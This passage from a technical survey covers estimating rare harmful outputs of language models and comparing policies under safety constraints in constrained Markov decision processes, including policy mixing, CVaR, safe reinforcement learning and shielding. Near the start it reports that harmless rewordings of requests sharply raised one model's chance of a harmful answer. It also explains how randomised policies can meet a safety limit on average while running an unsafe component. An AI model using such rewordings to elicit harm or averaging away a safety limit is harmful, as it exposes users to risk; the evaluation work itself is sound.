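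Small changes in wording had large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. For one request to Phi-4, the riskiest rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 0.19. A test that uses only one version of each request may therefore miss most of the risk.

They also predicted the worst case among new requests. If a share F of requests have a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independent requests exceeds τ is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 0.999 and n = 1,000, this chance is 63%. Using 30% of the reworded requests, they predicted it well for the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups. If no tested request exceeds τ, the observed F is 1 and the formula gives 0 for every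 n, so estimating the chance of exceeding a threshold that high still requires fitting the tail of the distribution.

### Measuring how severe a behaviour is

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the chance that a prompt produces severe behaviour of a measurable size, such as an extremely long answer, without access to the model's internals. Their method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It finds the length that 10% of answers exceed, then searches among the prompts that produce those longer answers for the length that 10% of their answers exceed. Three such steps reach events with a probability of 0.001. The average of five runs agreed with direct sampling in all four cases where they compared the two.

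Eshra and colleagues use short, mostly meaningless prompts built from another model's vocabulary. With one source of these prompts, the chance of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from about 0.1% to 100% across ten open models. It was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, each at a high reasoning setting. Changing the source of prompts could change a model's result by up to a factor of 100. The researchers stress that these are controlled comparisons, not estimates of how often such long answers occur in normal use.

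The intermediate lengths give a rough view of the tail. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10% of answers exceeded 878 tokens, 1% exceeded 1,719, 0.1% exceeded 8,118 and 0.03% reached 20,000. Between the first two lengths, the probability of a longer answer falls like a power law with index 3.4. The index is 1.5 over the next interval and 1.2 over the last. If answers could be arbitrarily long and the index stayed at 1.2, their length would have infinite variance but a finite mean, because the index is just above 1. A limit on length makes both finite. Four points from a single run are weak evidence for any particular index.

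### Frequency and size of harm

An elicitation probability lies between 0 and 1, so its mean is finite for every distribution of queries, but the size of the harm has no upper limit and its mean can be infinite. If one response in a million is harmful and the harm has a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and tail index 1.5, the mean harm per response is three millionths. If the index is 1 or lower, the mean is infinite, and it stays infinite even if harmful responses become a thousand times rarer.

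Even then, the largest harm has a median. Suppose a model gives a billion responses, of which 1,000 cause harms of independent sizes. The median of the largest harm is then about 38 times the minimum harm if the tail index is 2, and about 1,400 times if it is 1. If the index is 0.65, which is within the range that Chen and Wang report for losses from cyber incidents, the median is about 70,000 times the minimum. The forecast failure rate would be the same in all three cases.

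## Comparing policies by task reward and safety cost

Evaluators usually compare policies by their expected task reward and expected safety cost. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto frontier. To choose among them, evaluators often set a limit on expected cost and look for the policy with the highest expected reward within that limit.

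A process with such a limit is a constrained Markov decision process. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) uses the standard version, in which the reward and cost at each step are bounded and both returns are discounted. Both returns are then universally integrable, so the convex hull theorem applies.

### Policies that only a mixture beats

Comparing policies in pairs can fail to rule out bad ones. In *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits*, Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu (2026) plot the mean rewards of five actions in a bandit problem with two objectives, both to be maximized. No action dominates another, so all five look Pareto-optimal. But an agent can also choose its action at random, and the mean rewards of all such policies fill the convex hull of the five points. Only three of the actions lie on the hull's upper-right boundary. Each of the other two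 lies below it, so some random choice among those three dominates it.

A smaller example from the same paper has three actions, with mean rewards (0, 1), (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.25). Suppose the first number is the task reward and the second is the chance of avoiding an accident. Neither of the first two actions dominates the third, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives (0.25, 0.5), which matches the third action's task reward and cuts the accident risk from 75% to 50%.

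If some weighted average of the other actions is at least as good as a given action on every objective and better on at least one, that action never has the highest score under a weighted sum of the objectives with positive weights. In the example, positive weights u and v on the objectives give the first two actions scores of v and 0.5u. The higher of these always exceeds the third action's score of 0.25(u + v).

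The third action can be discarded only if the agent may randomise. If the task reward must be at least 0.25, the third action is the safest single choice, with a 25% chance of avoiding an accident, but the coin toss raises that chance to 50%.

If there are several task objectives and a separate safety limit, an evaluator has to remove the unsafe policies before finding the Pareto frontier. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that an unsafe policy can dominate the best safe one. Finding the frontier first could therefore eliminate good safe policies, or even all of them.

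### Finding the frontier with a linear program

A process with 20 states and three actions has about 3.5 billion deterministic memoryless policies, too many to evaluate one by one. Instead, one can work with state-action frequencies, the long-run shares of time the process spends in each state taking each action.

The average reward per step is the sum of each frequency times its reward, and the average cost has the same form. The frequencies must be non-negative and add up to 1, and the process must enter each state as often as it leaves it. These conditions are linear, so finding the highest average reward within a cost limit is a linear program. Standard software can solve it quickly, since the example has only 60 unknowns.

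Consider a machine that is either working or broken. The agent can run a working machine fast, for a reward of 2 and a 50% chance of breaking it, or slowly, for a reward of 1 and a 10% chance of breaking it. A broken machine earns nothing and takes one step to repair. The cost is the share of time the machine is broken, and the limit is 0.2. If f, s and b are the frequencies of running fast, running slowly and being broken, then

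b = 0.5f + 0.1s and f + s + b = 1.

Always running fast gives an average reward of 1.33 and a cost of 0.33, while always running slowly gives a reward of 0.91 and a cost of 0.09. At the limit, b = 0.2, so f = 0.3 and s = 0.5, and the average reward is 1.1. Solving the program again for other limits gives the frontier, which here is the segment between the two pure policies.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) describes the frontier for finite processes that settle into a single group of recurring states under every memoryless policy. The possible frequencies form a polytope, the higher-dimensional version of a polygon. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic memoryless policy, and the policies at neighbouring corners differ in exactly one state. As with the commuter, an optimum needs a mix of no more policies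 than there are objectives, but here they can all be memoryless. Two policies are therefore enough when there is one reward and one safety cost.

*Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves a sharper version for long-run averages with several limits. If the limits that bind at the optimum span r dimensions, the agent needs at most r + 1 deterministic policies and can choose among them with one random draw at the start. Redundant limits don't increase r. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) uses a similar argument to show that an agent that doesn't know which of n environments it faces needs to mix at most n policies to get the best guaranteed reward.

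The agent can also randomise during the run, but with different probabilities. To meet the limit with one draw, the operator runs the machine fast forever with probability 45% and slowly forever otherwise. To get the same averages by choosing afresh at each step when the machine is working, the operator runs it fast with probability 0.3/0.8 = 37.5%. The probabilities differ because a machine that always runs fast spends less of its time working than one that always runs slowly.

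### Reaching a goal within a safety limit of 0.85

Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems*, study an agent that should reach a goal while avoiding a hazard. Once the process enters either one, it stays there, so the long-run share of time at the goal equals the probability of reaching it, and state-action frequencies still work. But the process can now settle in different places, so the linear program needs a second set of variables to track how probability flows from the starting states to where the process ends up.

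Their simplest example shows why the agent needs memory. The agent can wait or try. Suppose each try reaches the goal with probability 8%, enters the hazard with probability 2%, and otherwise changes nothing. A memoryless policy that tries with any positive probability keeps trying until it reaches the goal or the hazard, so it enters the hazard 20% of the time. If the limit on entering the hazard is 10%, the only safe memoryless policy always waits and never reaches the goal. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start, and either always tries or always waits depending on the result, enters the hazard 10% of the time and reaches the goal 40% of the time.

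The gap in success rates can approach 100 percentage points. If one decisive try in 100 ends in the hazard and the limit on the hazard's probability is 0.99%, such a lottery can reach the goal 98% of the time, while the safe memoryless policy still never reaches it.

A larger example has six states and three actions, and the agent must avoid the hazard with probability at least 0.85. Omidi and colleagues solve the linear program and extract two memoryless policies from its solution.

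| Policy | Chance of reaching the goal | Chance of avoiding the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious memoryless policy | 0.383 | 0.957 |
| Risky memoryless policy | 0.591 | 0.813 |
| Optimal policy | 0.537 | 0.850 |

The cautious policy is safe but often misses the goal, and the risky one exceeds the safety cost limit. The optimal policy follows the risky one at first and switches permanently to the cautious one at a random time. It needs to remember only whether it has switched. Choosing the risky policy at the start with probability 74%, and the cautious one otherwise, gives the same task reward and safety cost.

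An agent may also need to remember what it has already visited. In *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026), the agent has two sets of target states, and its behaviour after reaching one still affects its chance of reaching the other. Memoryless policies can also be suboptimal there, but a policy that switches according to which targets the agent has reached can be optimal.

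### Limits that no policy attains

In these examples, some policy attains the optimum. In general, the achievable set may not contain all its limit points, and anyone making a safety claim then has to state whether some policy attains a value or a sequence of policies only approaches it.

Suppose a machine has a hidden fault. Each inspection removes the fault with probability 1/2 if it is still there, but the agent can't see whether it worked. Starting the machine earns a reward of 1 and causes an accident if the fault remains. If the agent starts the machine after n inspections, it earns the reward with an accident risk of 1/2ⁿ. More inspections can bring the risk arbitrarily close to 0, but no policy earns a reward of 1 with zero risk, because any policy that ever starts the machine has some risk.

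If the limit on risk is one in a million, 20 inspections are enough and the reward is 1. If the limit is exactly zero, the agent can never start the machine and the reward is 0. The risk can therefore be made as small as we like, but the machine can't run without some risk. To support a claim about a deployed agent, an evaluator has to name a policy and give that policy's risk.

### Costs that are infinite or undefined

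As in the try-or-wait process, any positive chance of following a policy with infinite expected cost, even one in a billion, makes the agent's expected cost infinite. A finite limit on expected cost therefore correctly rules out any mix that includes such a policy, but expected cost can't distinguish an agent that is almost always careful from one that is always reckless.

A policy with an infinite expected reward can decide the comparison even if it is rarely chosen. Suppose a careful policy has an expected safety cost of 1, a second policy has an infinite expected reward and an expected cost of 1,000, and the limit on expected cost is 2. Choosing the second policy with probability 0.1% and the careful policy otherwise gives an expected cost of 1.999 and an infinite expected reward. This mix meets the limit and has a higher expected reward than any policy whose expected reward is finite,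 although it follows the careful policy in an average of 999 runs out of 1,000.

If the cost has no defined expectation, the evaluator can instead use the probability that the damage exceeds a chosen threshold. This probability is the expectation of a bounded return, so Main and Randour's exact convex hull theorem applies to it however heavy-tailed the damage is. For the theorem to cover reward and risk together, the expected reward must also be finite under every policy, which the evaluator can ensure by capping the reward on each run.

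For example, suppose the damage under one policy has a standard Cauchy distribution, and under another it has ten times the spread. The chances that the damage exceeds 100 are 0.3% and 3.2%, and an even mix of the two policies has a chance of 1.7%, the average of the two. Losses of 101 and a billion count the same under this threshold, so an evaluator may want several thresholds. Each threshold adds an objective, so matching the values of all the objectives may require mixing more policies.

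### Medians and CVaR under mixing

Each policy's median cost can also be plotted against its reward, since a median exists even when the mean does not. However, the convex hull of these points does not show what mixtures of the policies achieve. Suppose policy A always costs 1, policy B always costs 100, and the agent chooses B with probability 10%. The mixture's median cost is 1, but the corresponding point on the segment between A and B has a cost of 10.9.

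| Summary of the cost | A | B | Weighted average | Value for the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 100 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Chance of a cost above 50 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Median | 1 | 100 | 10.9 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 10% of runs | 1 | 100 | 10.9 | 100 |

When an agent chooses randomly between policies A and B, the mean cost and the threshold probability of the mix are the weighted averages of their values for A and B. But if A costs 1 and B costs 100, the median cost stays at 1, below the weighted average, until the agent chooses B more than half the time. If B earns a reward of 10 and A earns nothing, the agent can get an expected reward of 5 at a median cost of 1, even though half of its runs cost 100. On the straight line between A and B, a cost of 1 comes with a reward of 0. The line also passes through a cost of 50, but no mix has that median cost.

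With CVaR, the hull errs in the other direction. It can make mixtures look safer than they are, because the CVaR of a mixture is never below the weighted average of its parts' CVaRs. The mixture's CVaR can also exceed that of every part. Suppose one policy has a cost of 100 in 10% of runs and zero in the rest, and another always has a cost of 50. Over the worst 20% of runs, each has an average cost of 50. In an even mixture, 5% of runs have a cost of 100 and 50% have a cost of 50, so the average over the worst 20% is (5 × 100 + 15 × 50)/20 = 62.5. If the limit on CVaR is 60, the mixture violates it even though both policies meet it.

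This follows from the CVaR formula used for the repeated bet. For costs, CVaR is the smallest value of g + e/α over all levels g, where e is the expected excess of the cost above g. For a fixed g, a mixture of policies has a value equal to the weighted average of the policies' values, but the g that gives the smallest value differs between policies. An evaluator can therefore fix g, plot each policy's expected excess above it, and use the convex hull of the plotted points, as long as the expected costs are finite. A policy meets the CVaR limit if g + e/α is within that limit for at least one g.

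### A safe average with an unsafe part

The main objection to mixing policies is that a mixture can meet a safety limit on average while one of its policies exceeds it. In the six-state example, the agent can attain the optimum by choosing the risky policy with probability 74%. When it chooses that policy, its chance of entering the hazard is 19%, above the 15% limit. Someone near the agent on that run can reasonably object that they are not protected by the chance that it would have chosen a safer policy.

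The randomisation can also be hard to explain, especially in medicine, because it leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, as Grand-Clément notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

The strength of the objection depends on when the agent randomises. In the machine example, a single draw at the start leaves 45% of machines running fast forever, and each of these is broken a third of the time. If the operator instead draws again at every working step, each machine is broken a fifth of the time in the long run, with probability 1. Both methods give the same expected averages, but every machine meets the limit only when the operator draws at every step. Repeated draws can't achieve this when the harm happens at most once and can't be undone, as in the reach-avoid examples.

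The same averaging can occur during training, when an agent runs many policies one after another. Li and colleagues note that classical methods for constrained reinforcement learning guarantee safety only on average or in the limit, and allow violations during training. Cautious episodes can then offset dangerous ones in the average. Treating safety as one more objective doesn't help, because whether the final policy is safe depends on how heavily safety is weighted.

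Newer methods require every policy the agent runs to meet the limit. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the agent starts with a policy it knows is safe by some margin. Before each episode, the agent estimates the reward of other policies optimistically and their safety pessimistically, then runs the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that still look safe. When its estimate of the known policy's safety is too uncertain, it runs that policy to gather data. In the bandit version, this happens only about log K times in K rounds.

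With high probability, the expected total cost is within the limit in every episode. The regret after K episodes grows like √K, as it does in ordinary bandit problems with finite variance. But the regret is also inversely proportional to the known policy's safety margin, so an agent that starts close to the limit learns slowly. The guarantee also covers processes with very many states, provided that rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features. An earlier method for such processes allowed violations, and its computing time grew exponentially with episode length.

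Li and colleagues extend this kind of guarantee to several task objectives, with limits that can apply to a whole episode or to a single step. After T episodes, the policy's shortfall from the optimum shrinks like 1/√T. They suggest that a slow, rule-based controller could serve as the known safe policy for a self-driving car. If the agent must find a safe policy itself, some violations occur, but their total stays below a constant however long training lasts. Both methods assume a fixed number of steps with costs between 0 and 1, so neither covers infinite expected costs.

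These methods stop the agent from averaging across episodes, but it can still average within an episode, because the methods limit a policy's expected cost and a policy may randomise. By Kuhn's theorem, randomising during an episode can produce the same results as drawing a pure policy at the start. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between a policy with a 20% risk and one with no risk can therefore count as running a single policy with a 10% risk.

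*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that restricts the agent's choices at each step and tracks a violation budget, the probability of harm still allowed. The agent chooses an action together with a budget for each possible next state, and the expected next budget must not exceed the current one. The total probability of harm therefore never exceeds the initial budget. If the transition probabilities are unknown, the shield estimates a range for each from samples and uses the worst case within those ranges.

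Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield allows only safe policies and, under mild conditions, that an exact shield allows every safe policy. But the expected next budget also averages over the agent's own random choices. With a budget of 10%, the agent may therefore toss a coin between using 20% and using nothing, which is the kind of lottery that the objection is about.

In tests on three environments, shields that used a single best estimate of each probability often fell short of the required safety level when data were scarce. The robust shields met that level, though they earned less reward with few samples and sometimes could not be built. Each result comes from 15 test episodes for each of three random seeds, too few to detect rare violations, so the proof is better evidence of safety than the tests.

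Fully answering the objection requires applying the limit to every pure policy in the mix. The best policy may then be much harder to find, because the linear program relies on randomisation and the problem is NP-complete for pure memoryless policies.

The loss in performance can be small, though, if the agent has memory. In the example with an 8% chance of reaching the goal on each try, an agent that tosses a coin to choose its policy reaches the goal 40% of the time, but half of its runs use a policy with a 20% risk of entering the hazard. An agent that tries at most six times and then waits forever needs no coin toss. It reaches the goal 37.5% of the time and enters the hazard 9.4% of the time, which is within the 10% limit.
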